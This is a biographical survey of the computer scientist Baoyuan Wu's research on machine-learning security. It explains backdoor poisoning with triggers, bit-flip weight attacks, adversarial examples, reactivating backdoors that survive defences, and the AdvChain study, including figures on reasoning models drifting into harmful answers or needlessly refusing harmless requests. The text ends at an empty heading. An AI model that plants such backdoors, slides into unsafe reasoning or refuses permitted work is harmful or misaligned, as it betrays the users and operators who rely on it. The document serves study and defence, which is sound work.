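# Baoyuan Wu: career and research in AI security

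## Education and posts, from Beijing to Shenzhen

Baoyuan Wu (吴保元) is a Chinese computer scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen), a university in southern China that opened in 2014. He works on the security of machine-learning systems, studying how attackers can tamper with a model so that it fails when they choose, and how the model's owner can detect and repair the tampering. Researchers in AI security are most likely to know him for BackdoorBench, a public test suite for attacks that make a trained model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, and for two long surveys that classify the field's attacks and defences under one scheme.

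Most of this work concerns three kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker tampers with and when. One small example illustrates all three.

### Three ways to attack one classifier

A company might put a camera over its door and train a small neural network to classify each photograph as "employee" or "visitor". The door opens for employees. The network is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. It uses these weights to compute a score for each class from the pixels, then outputs the class with the higher score. Training runs thousands of labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels.

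An attacker who wants to get a visitor through the door can interfere as early as the training data. The attacker pastes a small yellow square, the trigger, into a corner of some photographs of visitors, labels them "employee" and slips these poisoned samples into the company's collection. During training, the network learns that a yellow square means "employee", along with everything the company wanted it to learn. This is a backdoor attack. The finished network sorts ordinary photographs about as well as one trained on clean data, so the company won't find the problem by testing it on ordinary photographs, but it classifies a visitor wearing the yellow square as an employee, and the visitor gets in.

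Someone inspecting that training set might notice the squares or the visitors labelled as employees, so more careful attackers avoid both. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that keep the correct labels on the poisoned samples, attacks that vary the trigger from one image to the next, and one that uses reflections as the trigger.

They study the weight attack, which happens after training, when the network is already stored in the memory of the device by the door. The attacker changes a few of the stored weights without touching the data or the training. Devices often store each weight as a short row of binary digits, or bits. In an eight-bit row, the first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1, so 00000101 stands for 5 steps on the network's scale. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which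 stands for −123. A change that large in a weight that feeds the "visitor" score can reverse the decision at the door. Attackers can flip bits physically with a laser beam or with Row Hammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours.

Choosing which bits to flip is the hard part. A network may hold millions of weights, every flip takes time, and flipping can leave traces such as suspicious cache activity. Bai and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem and look for the set of at most k flips that minimises λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. L₁ measures how far the network's output for the attacked image is from the wrong answer the attacker wants, L₂ measures the errors on all other images, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. A low total means the attack works and is hard to notice because it causes few errors on other images.

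They tried this on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet and stored at eight bits per weight. Pushing one chosen image into a chosen wrong class took 7.37 bit flips on average. The attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.09%. A second version computes a trigger together with the flips. It needed 3.4 flips, and the network assigned 95.63% of the images carrying the trigger to the attacker's class. The altered network behaves just like a backdoored one, although nobody poisoned its training data. All these results depend on the attacker knowing the whole model and where each weight sits in memory, and being able to flip any bit at will. They show how much harm such access would allow, but not how hard it is to get.

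The third attacker changes only the picture that reaches the network, not the data or the weights. The attacker alters many pixels, each too slightly for a person to see, to lower the "visitor" score and raise the "employee" score until "employee" is higher. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker who can read the weights can compute the changes directly. Otherwise, the attacker may send the system many trial pictures and observe its answers, or build the picture against a different network and hope that it fools this one too. The network itself is unchanged, so it treats everyone else at the door as before.

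A defense against one of these attacks may not work against another. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This works against adversarial examples but may fail against a backdoor introduced through poisoned data. A vendor's claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the vendor names the attack.

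The same survey divides the life of a system into five stages (pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference, which is ordinary use) and describes what the defender controls at each. A company that gathers its own door photographs can search them for poisoned samples before training, and it can also change the training procedure. If it buys the finished network from someone else, it has to detect and remove any backdoor using only the network and perhaps a small set of clean photographs. Once the device is installed, the company can keep a signature of the weights and check periodically that it still matches. During inference, it can only reject an incoming picture or clean it up.

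Matching each attack to a single stage is a useful simplification. The journal version of *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, describes backdoor attacks as spanning pre-training, training and inference. The door example fits this description, because the attacker prepares the photographs before training begins and the visitor has to arrive later with the yellow square.

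### The posts in order

Wu trained in image recognition before moving into security. He took his doctorate under Baogang Hu at the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition, part of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing. Pattern recognition is an older name for much of what people now call machine learning, in which a computer learns to sort images, sounds or other data into categories. Wu dates the degree to June 2014. The same year appears in dblp's *Baoyuan Wu*, an entry in the main public bibliography of computer science, and in Shandong University's *人工智能前沿技术高端学术论坛(八)* (2021), a notice for a talk in a series on frontier AI. The notice also lists Hu as the supervisor and the field as pattern recognition and intelligent systems.

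From September 2011 to September 2013, before receiving the doctorate, Wu was a visiting student in Qiang Ji's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, working on computer vision. Wu is the only source for the exact months, but the publications are consistent with them. Hu and Ji both co-authored a 2013 conference paper with Wu on grouping the faces in a video by person, and another in 2014 on learning from images with incomplete labels.

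Wu then went to Saudi Arabia as a postdoctoral fellow with Bernard Ghanem at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). KAUST's page *Baoyuan Wu* lists Wu as a former member of its Image and Video Understanding Lab, working on machine learning for computer vision from September 2014 to November 2016. Wu gives the start date as August 2014.

In November 2016 Wu joined Tencent AI Lab, a research arm of the Chinese internet company Tencent, as a Senior Researcher, and he later became a Principal Researcher. The starting date is fairly secure, since KAUST says Wu left that month and lists Senior Researcher at Tencent AI Lab as his next position. Shandong University confirms both job titles and adds that Wu led the release of a matrix of security threats to AI systems while at the company. The end date, August 2020, comes only from Wu.

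By August 2021 he was an associate professor in the School of Data Science at CUHK-Shenzhen, according to Shandong University's announcement of an online lecture he was to give on the 28th of that month. The lecture covered backdoor attacks at the training stage, weight attacks at deployment and adversarial examples at testing, and according to the abstract it would present a single mathematical framework for all three. The surveys on attacks and defences grew out of the same idea. The attack survey first appeared as a preprint in February 2023 and the defence survey that December. dblp lists the journal version of the defence survey in a 2026 issue.

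Wu's papers from these years add detail about his professorship, because authors list where they work at the time of writing. In July 2022, in the paper with Bai and colleagues, Wu listed the School of Data Science and a laboratory at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. The school appears again in December 2023, in the survey of defences, where eight of the ten authors share it, and in January 2024, in a revised version of the survey of attacks by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*. These addresses are good evidence that Wu held a post at the school on those dates, but they don't show his rank.

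On 13 February 2025 the university opened a School of Artificial Intelligence, its eighth school. In CUHK Campus Collaboration Office's *CUHK(SZ) launches new School of Artificial Intelligence to advance AI research*, the university's president, Xu Yangsheng, says the main motive was to keep up with developments in the field worldwide, and also mentions training top AI talent. At the launch, Fan Jianqing, the school's academic dean, spoke of AI's promise for scientific discovery and named security and ethics among the challenges ahead. The school's mission includes security and ethics, so Wu's subject was part of its work from the start.

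CUHK-Shenzhen lists professors in machine learning, computer vision, speech and language processing, robotics, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in science and engineering. The dean on that list, Haizhou Li, works on speech and language.

Wu moved from the School of Data Science to the new school in October 2025, eight months after it opened. He is a tenured associate professor there and assistant dean for research. The month of the move and both titles come from Wu himself. In January 2026 dblp still listed him at the School of Data Science, but that is weak evidence against the move, since bibliographies are often slow to record a change of school within one university.

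## Research before the professorship: optimisation, image labelling and attacks on AI systems

Wu's publication list begins in 2011 with a paper on clustering, written with his supervisor Baogang Hu. A clustering program sorts items into groups without being given the correct groups in advance. Much of his work over the next seven years dealt with similar problems, in which a program has to choose between definite answers to a question, such as whose face this is or whether a photograph shows a tree, with only part of the information it needs. Papers on attacks on AI systems first appear in the list in 2019.

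### Grouping faces in video

In 2013 Wu published two conference papers on sorting the faces in a video by person. A detector finds the faces in each frame, and the program joins detections that look alike and are close together in consecutive frames into short runs, or tracklets. All the faces in one tracklet belong to the same person, and two faces in the same frame belong to different people. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) built these rules into the clustering in *Constrained Clustering and Its Application to Face Clustering in Videos*.

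The rules help less when someone turns away and the detector loses the face, because the person's next tracklet may start in profile and look like someone else's. In *Simultaneous Clustering and Tracklet Linking for Multi-Face Tracking in Videos*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2013) therefore had the program alternate between grouping tracklets by person and linking them into longer tracks. Tracklets in the same group are more likely to be linked, and linked tracklets are more likely to stay in the same group. Links also help separate people. If tracklet A is linked to B, and B shares a frame with C, then A and C belong to different people. The program usually settled in fewer than ten rounds.

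They tested it on three videos. In a 40-second clip with 50 tracklets, showing four people who often turn their heads, the share of faces in the right group rose from 67.83% with clustering alone to 92.57%. In a clip where people mostly face the camera, the share stayed at 94.95%. The hardest test was a full episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, where the gain was modest, from 59.61% to 66.77%. The method also requires the number of people in advance, which is easy to supply for a sitcom with a fixed cast and harder for street footage.

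### Photographs with missing labels

Wu's other doctoral subject was training data that people have labelled incompletely. For example, one photograph of a house in the ESP Game collection has labels marking "house" and "tree" as present and "blue" and "forest" as absent. "Home" and "green" are missing from the labels, although both fit the picture. Many earlier methods counted every missing label as absent, so a program trained on this photograph would wrongly learn that "home" does not describe it.

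In *Multi-label learning with missing labels for image annotation*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2015) distinguished absent labels from missing ones by writing +1 for a label that is present, −1 for one that is absent and 0 for one that is missing. Their program filled in the zeros by assuming that similar images should have similar labels, and that labels with similar meanings should apply to similar sets of images. It applied the first assumption through a penalty equal, apart from a scaling factor, to the sum of V(i, j) × (Z(i) − Z(j))² over all pairs of images, where V(i, j) is the similarity of images i and j, and Z(i) is the predicted label, +1 or −1, for image i. If two photographs look nearly the same, labelling one "home" and the other "not home" adds a lot to the penalty. A second penalty does the same for pairs of labels.

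The second assumption depends on a measure of which labels are close in meaning. If no outside source provides one, the method counts how often two labels appear together in the training data. This could fail for "house" and "home", because someone who has typed one may not bother to type the other.

*Multi-label Learning with Missing Labels* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier conference version, was transductive: it filled in labels only for images already in the collection. The 2015 method learns a classifier that also works on new images. Wu and his co-authors tested it on three photograph collections and on 327 pictures of faces, where the labels were small muscle movements such as a raised cheek or a tightened eyelid. Even trained experts find some of these movements hard to tell apart, so labels go missing there too. The method did better than several existing ones.

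After moving to KAUST, Wu added firmer rules. *ML-MG* (Wu, Lyu and Ghanem, 2015) took a hierarchy of labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Under this hierarchy, a picture labelled "dog" must also be labelled "animal", even if breaking the rule would improve the score elsewhere. The 2015 paper used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem with several constraints into pieces and solves them in turn. *Multi-label Learning with Missing Labels using Mixed Dependency Graphs* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2018) expanded this work for a journal. Wu's best-known result from KAUST also uses ADMM.

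### Lp-Box ADMM

Deciding which labels apply to a picture means answering a series of yes-or-no questions. This can be written as an integer programme, in which the task is to find the values of n variables, each either 0 or 1, that make a function f(x) as small as possible while meeting any other conditions. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations. A common shortcut allows every value between 0 and 1, solves that easier problem and rounds the result, but the rounded answer may break the conditions or be a poor one.

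In *ℓp-Box ADMM*, Wu and Ghanem (2016) avoid rounding by replacing the requirement that each variable be 0 or 1 with two conditions that a continuous method can handle. The point x must lie in the box [0,1]ⁿ, so every variable is between 0 and 1, and also on the sphere ‖x − ½‖ₚᵖ = n/2ᵖ. The left side of the equation raises each variable's distance from ½ to the power p and adds the results. Inside the box, each distance is at most ½, so each variable adds at most 1/2ᵖ. The sum can equal n/2ᵖ only if every distance is exactly ½, which means every variable is 0 or 1.

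With n = 2 and p = 2, the box is a square with corners at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the sphere is a circle centred on (½, ½) with radius √½, about 0.71. The circle passes through all four corners but lies outside the square between them, because the middle of each side is only 0.5 from the centre. The circle and square therefore meet only at the corners, which are the four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers.

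The algorithm keeps three versions of the answer: x, a copy z₁ that stays in the box, and a copy z₂ that stays on the sphere. Each round has three steps.

1. Choose the x that makes f small while staying close to both copies and meeting the other conditions. If f is quadratic, this mostly comes down to solving one system of linear equations.
2. Update the copies. For z₁, cut off anything below 0 or above 1. For z₂ with p = 2, move straight towards or away from the centre until the point is on the sphere.
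3. Add the remaining gaps between x and the copies to a running tally, which shifts the next round's choices towards closing them.

Suppose x = (0.8, 0.3), leaving aside f and the tallies. x is already in the square, so z₁ = (0.8, 0.3). Moving x out to the circle gives z₂ = (1.09, 0.11). If both copies count equally, the next x is halfway between them, at (0.94, 0.20), which is closer to the corner (1, 0). In a real problem, f also affects x and may move it to a different corner. When x, z₁ and z₂ agree, the answer is both in the box and on the sphere, so every entry is 0 or 1.

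Wu and Ghanem prove that this process converges when the function being minimised is quadratic, the conditions are linear and p = 2. The proof assumes that the weights on the gaps settle at finite values, which the user can arrange, and that the tallies stay bounded and eventually stop changing. Wu and Ghanem can't guarantee the second assumption in every case, though it held in all their experiments. If both assumptions hold, x settles on a yes-or-no answer that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for points that may be the best in their neighbourhood.

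The theorem guarantees that the answer satisfies the constraints, but not that it is a good one. The allowed points are corners with no other allowed point nearby, so each is trivially the best in its neighbourhood and satisfies the KKT conditions. Wu and Ghanem say that they don't guarantee the global optimum.

The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. In one, the task was to separate a photograph of 500,000 pixels into foreground and background. Lp-Box ADMM came within 0.5% of the exact optimum in 7 seconds on a graphics card, while the usual relaxation was about 3.6% off after 127 seconds. An exact algorithm built for this kind of problem took less than a second. On a clustering problem with 214 glass samples, Lp-Box ADMM took 0.45 seconds and found a better solution than a competing method that ran for almost an hour. It looks like a good general tool for problems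 that have no specialised algorithm.

Wu says in his own summary that "ANY integer programming problem" can be "naturally and efficiently solved" this way. The 2016 preprint supports at most the claim that the method can be applied to any such problem, not that it solves them all efficiently. The box and the sphere can replace the yes-or-no condition in any integer programme, and Wu and Ghanem describe the method as applicable to all of them. But they tested three kinds of problem, all quadratic, and with another cost function the first step of each round may itself be hard to solve. Integer programming in general is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Choosing which stored bits to flip in a weight attack is also an integer programme, since each bit either flips or doesn't.

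### From image datasets to attacks at Tencent

In his early work at Tencent, Wu continued his research on images with several labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa may count only as "dog". *Tencent ML-Images* (2019), by Wu, Weidong Chen and others, describes a collection of 18 million images in 11,000 categories, with several labels per image. The team trained a ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-18, on it for 90 hours. In October 2018 Tencent released the database, the code and a trained model, which classified 80.73% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. It is impossible to tell from that figure how much the model gained from having several labels per image and how much from having millions more pictures. Other image classifiers have since passed 90% on the same test.

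Wu was also third of five authors on *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018), which Kaihua Tang led and which was a best-paper finalist at CVPR 2019, one of the main computer-vision conferences. The paper describes a program that arranges the objects in a picture into a tree and uses the tree to work out how they relate. The tree's shape depends on the picture and the question someone asks about it. No dataset lists the correct trees, so the program learns to build them by trial and error.

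Wu co-authored seven papers accepted at CVPR 2019, two of them about attacks. He was joint first author of the one on attacking programs that write image captions. The other, *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019), by Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su, Wu and others, tested several leading face-recognition models against an attacker who sees only the system's final decisions. They found the models "extremely vulnerable", and their attack also succeeded against a face-recognition system in commercial use. Dong did most of the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab. The result applies to the models of 2019 and doesn't show how often criminals attempted similar attacks. In the summer of 2020, Wu had three papers at ECCV, another large vision conference. Two were about attacks and the third was about images with several labels.

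### The AI security threat matrix

Tencent published *AISecMatrix*, a catalogue of ways to attack an AI system, on 18 September 2020, just after Wu left the company. It credits six people at Tencent AI Lab, with Wu first, and six at Tencent Zhuque Lab, a security team the company had set up the year before.

The matrix follows the format of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer networks. It covers the stages of an AI system's life in order, and most entries include a short explanation and some advice for defenders.

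| Part of the system's life | Examples of entries |
|---|---|
| Software, hardware and suppliers | Bugs in shared code libraries, malicious model files, hardware backdoors |
| Data | Data poisoning, backdoors planted through data |
| Training | Recovering private data from training updates, tampering with code, backdoors planted by an outside training service |
| Deployment | Recovering training data from the finished model, changing stored weights |
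| Use | Adversarial examples on screen and in the physical world, copying a model through repeated queries |
| Model architecture | Working out the network's design from its answers or from activity on a shared machine |
| Consequences | Wrong decisions, leaked information |

The range is wider than in Wu's own papers, which mostly deal with data, weights and inputs. A company could protect its model against attacks on all three and still lose control of it by loading a file from an untrusted source.

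Tencent Tech's *What's Inside Tencent's AI Security Attack Matrix*, a summary of the company's announcement, describes three levels of maturity: well-established attacks, attacks still under research and potential threats. One entry describes a real incident from June 2020, when Microsoft warned that intruders had installed mining software on badly configured machine-learning clusters. Another describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers cut a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits out of 93 million. A security team can use the matrix to check for attacks it has overlooked, but would need other evidence to decide what to fix first, because the matrix doesn't measure how often each technique is used.

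According to the entry on tampering with stored weights, academics seldom discuss such attacks, and finding the right weights to change is still an open problem. Wu was already working on that problem, and in January 2021 a conference accepted an earlier paper by Bai, Wu and others on choosing which bits to flip.

Tencent Tech calls the matrix the industry's first framework of its kind, and it was the first by only a few weeks. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced that on 22 October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, had released their own catalogue, the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), with contributions from 11 organisations. Its project page is dated 29 September, eleven days after Tencent's release, and it also follows ATT&CK. The releases were so close together that the two teams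 probably had the same idea independently. That December, a research institute under China's industry ministry published a national framework for AI security, *人工智能安全框架* (2020), with Tencent among the contributors.

Such catalogues now have to cover systems that barely existed in 2020. Zhuque Lab works on the security of language models and AI agents and has released an open-source tool that tests AI systems by attacking them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* is part of an open catalogue of threats and defences that contributors keep updating.

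## Research at CUHK-Shenzhen: benchmarks and defences tested by experiment

The Tencent matrix listed attacks with some advice for defenders on each, but a list can't show whether the advice works. Wu's group in Shenzhen has studied that question, mostly for backdoor attacks. It tests other researchers' attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions, and it also designs its own defences.

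### BackdoorBench

In *BackdoorBench* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues describe a field that developed too quickly for researchers to check their results properly. Researchers usually compared a new defence with only a few older ones, on a few models and datasets, and made different assumptions about what the attacker could do. Rival methods were also hard to reproduce. As a result, readers could not always tell which of two reportedly successful defences was better.

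BackdoorBench is shared software for testing backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. The group presented the first version, with 8 attacks and 9 defences, in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The second version has 20 attacks and 32 defences. In each test, the software carries out an attack on a standard image collection, which produces a poisoned dataset and a backdoored network. The defence then gets roughly what a real defender might have, such as the poisoned data, or the backdoored network and a small set of clean images. Finally, the software tests the repaired network on ordinary images and on images carrying the trigger. The group also publishes the results and the backdoored networks, so other researchers can test a new defence without repeating the attacks.

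The published comparison covers only some of the software's methods, pairing 12 of the attacks with 16 of the defences. It uses four networks, four image collections and five poisoning ratios (the share of training images that the attacker alters) from 0.1% to 10%. Testing every combination would take 12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360 tests. Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about three quarters of that.

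Three measures matter most. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. Robust accuracy is the share of those images that the network still classifies correctly.

For the door camera, the last two measures amount to the same thing. There are only two classes, so a visitor wearing the yellow square whom the network doesn't call an employee must be a visitor, which is correct. With more classes they come apart. Take an invented example, a network that reads 43 kinds of traffic sign and has a backdoor that turns any sign with a certain sticker into "speed limit 80". The tester shows it 1,000 other signs with the sticker:

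| Invented example | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Read as "speed limit 80" (attack success rate) | 970 (97%) | 30 (3%) |
| Read correctly (robust accuracy) | 20 (2%) | 400 (40%) |
| Read as some other wrong sign | 10 (1%) | 570 (57%) |

A car relying on this network would still misread most signs with the sticker, even though the low attack success rate makes the defence look almost completely effective. Some summary scores are misleading in the same way. The defence effectiveness rate, which many papers report, takes the fall in attack success, subtracts any fall in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If clean accuracy fell from 98% to 96% in the example, the score would be (0.94 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.96, close to perfect. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second score that replaces the fall in attack success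 with the rise in robust accuracy. Here it would be (0.38 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.68.

### What the tests found

Most defences in the comparison weakened most backdoors with little loss of accuracy on clean images. They did best against BadNets, an early attack that uses a small visible patch like the yellow square. Blended, another early attack, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and remained effective against most defences on all four collections.

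Defences were better at stopping the attacker's answer than at restoring the right one, and this gap grew with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, larger on the datasets with 43 and 100 classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. A defence tested only on CIFAR-10 has therefore been tested on the easiest of the four datasets. Most defences also had clearly lower effectiveness scores on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three.

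The most surprising result was that backdoors were often easier to remove when more of the training images were poisoned. One defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, relies on the fact that networks tend to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. Early in training it sets aside the 500 images that look most suspicious, and it later trains the network to forget them. Against one attack at a poisoning ratio of 10%, all 500 were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so the defence trained the network to forget 500 clean images. Heavy poisoning makes the poisoned images easier to detect, so a test at a single high ratio can make a defence look better than it is.

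Results, and therefore any ranking of defences, also depend on settings. Defences that prune a network, by removing the units suspected of causing the backdoor, performed very differently depending on how much they removed. *SoK* (2025), an outside review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists 183 of them and tests 15 with their default settings. It says that using the defaults probably made several look worse than they are.

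Other researchers have built on the software. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) added five defences to it, then used it to run 122,236 experiments on 16 defences in 288 attack scenarios. This is good evidence that the code is useful outside Shenzhen, although the need for additions also shows how quickly such a collection becomes outdated.

None of these numbers carry over to large language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list, so a program can count its right and wrong answers. A language model writes free text, and a backdoor might make it insert a flaw into code or slant its advice on one subject, so someone has to judge whether a reply is what the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy also has no simple equivalent, because many replies may be acceptable. Many of the defences also assume a clean sample of the training data, often 5% of it, which the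 user of a language model would rarely have. Wu and colleagues say their tests mainly cover computer vision and that they plan to extend them to language and generative models.

### The Neural Polarizer

One of the group's own defences is for a company that suspects a network it bought has a backdoor, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target class. Many defences for this situation adjust the whole network, which can damage what it has learned when there are few clean images to train on.

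In *Neural Polarizer* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues insert one small layer near the end of the network and leave the rest unchanged. By that stage, the network represents the image as a stack of grids, each recording how strongly one feature appears at each position. The new layer replaces the values at each position with weighted mixtures of those values. At first, it passes everything through unchanged. Training then adjusts the weights to weaken the trigger's features while letting the others through. The method is named after the polarizing filter, which blocks light waves vibrating in some directions and lets others pass.

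Training needs examples of the trigger, which the defender doesn't have, so the method makes substitutes. For each clean image x with correct class y, it takes the most probable wrong class, t, as a guess at the attacker's class. It then computes a small change to the image that pushes the network towards t. The altered image, x′, is an adversarial example standing in for a poisoned one. The layer then learns to make this total small:

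λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃

Here s(c, x) is the probability that the network, with the new layer in place, gives to class c for image x.

- L₁ = −log s(y, x) is low when the network classifies the clean image correctly.
- L₂ = −log(1 − s(t, x′)) is low when the altered image no longer looks like class t. If the network gives t a probability of 0.9, L₂ is about 2.3, and at 0.1 it is about 0.1.
- L₃ = −log s(y, x′) − log(1 − s(k, x′)), where k is the most probable wrong class for x′, is low when the network gives the altered image its correct class.

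In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, λ₁ was 1 and the other two weights were 0.4. The method alternates between computing new altered images and adjusting the layer, for 50 passes through the clean data.

Most of the defence's effect comes from the substitutes. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer on clean images alone, the Blended attack still succeeded 99.63% of the time, compared with 0.41% under the full objective.

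They compared the method with six others on CIFAR-10, using 2,500 clean images and a poisoning ratio of 10%. The accuracy and attack figures below are averages over eight attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 94.9% | – |
| Fine-pruning (cuts units, then retrains) | 92.5% | 15.5% | 1,169 s |
| ANP (cuts sensitive units) | 92.8% | 23.0% | 59 s |
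| i-BAU (retrains the whole network) | 89.0% | 6.1% | 57 s |
| Neural Polarizer | 90.7% | 1.6% | 55 s |

The Neural Polarizer removed far more of the attacks' effect than the other defences in the table, and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the success rate of the Blended attack from 97.57% to 0.12%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 55.53% to 49.62%. It is faster than its two fastest rivals by too little to matter, but it also needs little data, which is more useful. With only 50 clean images, it held three attacks to success rates between 0.2% and 10.8%.

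Two cautions follow from BackdoorBench. The main tables give clean accuracy and attack success but not robust accuracy, so they don't show how often the repaired network correctly classifies images containing the trigger, even though L₃ trains it to do so. The main tests also used only one poisoning ratio, 10%. In a further experiment at 5%, the Blended attack succeeded 11.06% of the time, compared with 0.41% at 10%.

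Another weakness of the method is that it relies on a guess of the attacker's target class. In *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses. Training against the true class steadily removed the backdoor, while training against a wrong class failed and random guesses made the attack success rate fluctuate.

The company doesn't know the attacker's target class when it repairs the network, but a successful attack reveals it, because the backdoored network outputs that class. The new version therefore trains the filter for every possible class in advance. It first runs each picture through the original network, treats the output as the suspected class, and then runs the picture again with the filter set for that class. In the simplest design each class has its own layer, so hundreds of classes would require hundreds of layers. To avoid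 this, the team also built two designs in which all the classes share one filter.

On the traffic-sign collection, the best of the new designs reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 3.9% with the original method to 0.2%, and raised clean accuracy from 96.9% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, another design kept the average success rate at about 3% to 4% at four poisoning ratios below 10%. The drawback is that every picture passes through the network twice.

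Zhu and colleagues also prove that the new method's training objective limits how often the backdoor attack can succeed. They define a risk as how often some change to the image, up to a chosen size, could push the repaired network into the class that the original network picked. The attack success rate can't exceed this risk if the trigger is no larger than the chosen size, but the defender has to choose that size without knowing the trigger.

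### Backdoors that survive a defence

A network can still contain a backdoor when the attack success rate is low. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024), Wu's group measured how much of the original backdoor remained in networks after a defence had apparently removed it. They found that backdoors lay dormant and that an attacker could reactivate them while the network was in use. The attack worked on image classifiers and on models that learn to match pictures with text, including in tests where the attacker couldn't see inside the defended network. It worked less well when the defender added random noise to every input.

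The figures in the previous tables therefore show only that the original trigger stopped working. A different input might still activate the same backdoor. The Neural Polarizer, for example, adds a filter but leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who removes the filter restores the backdoor. A company that can retrain from clean data has a stronger reason to do so than the benchmark scores alone suggest.

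### AdvChain and errors in reasoning

The group has since turned to large reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often make these models safer by training them on examples in which the model reasons calmly to a refusal. In *AdvChain* (2025), Zhu, Wu and colleagues argue that such examples leave out something important, because the model never sees how to recover from a mistake. (The Wu in second place is Xinyu Wu. Baoyuan Wu is the corresponding author.)

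They call the resulting failure a snowball effect. They had GPT-4o, another language model, rate each step in answers from DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, and from a version of it with extra safety training. The scale ran from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In the cases they examined, the early steps often averaged below 1.5 and the last ones frequently passed 4. With harmless requests, a small doubt could grow until the model refused. Because they selected cases that began well and ended badly, some rise in the ratings was certain. The ratings show that the rise can be gradual, but not how common it is.

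AdvChain trains the model on 1,000 examples that contain a mistake and its correction. In 800 of them, the reasoning begins to drift towards helping with a harmful request, then a correction points out the danger and leads back to a refusal. In the other 200, the reasoning becomes needlessly suspicious of a harmless request, then a correction points this out and leads to a helpful answer. A stronger language model wrote the mistakes and corrections into existing examples.

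The team tested the method on small open models and compared it with four other kinds of safety training. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that can sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer program. For the middle column, the team gave the model the start of a line of reasoning that had already gone wrong and let the model continue it.

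| Safety training | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, corrupted reasoning | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.0% | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 8.0% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 38.0% | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| UnsafeChain, 1,000 examples | 26.0% | 60.7% | 24.8% |
| RealSafe-R1, 15,000 examples | 2.0% | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain, 1,000 examples | 4.5% | 9.3% | 18.0% |

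RealSafe-R1 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than AdvChain on HarmBench, but it refused two thirds of the harmless requests. AdvChain used a fifteenth as many training examples and refused harmless requests barely more often than the original model did. It also had little effect on mathematics and programming ability. The score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 92.8% to 93.4%, while scores fell by two points on a harder set and by one point on programming.

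The result in the middle column is weaker than it looks. The test had 150 items, so AdvChain's lead over RealSafe-R1 is only eight answers. AdvChain also had an advantage because the team made the test and the training examples in much the same way, by having a language model insert a wrong turn into sound reasoning. There is still a trade-off between caution and helpfulness. With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, more of the first kind made the model safer, and more of the second kind made it refuse less. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only single exchanges, so an attack spread over several messages might still succeed.

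### Deepfake detection

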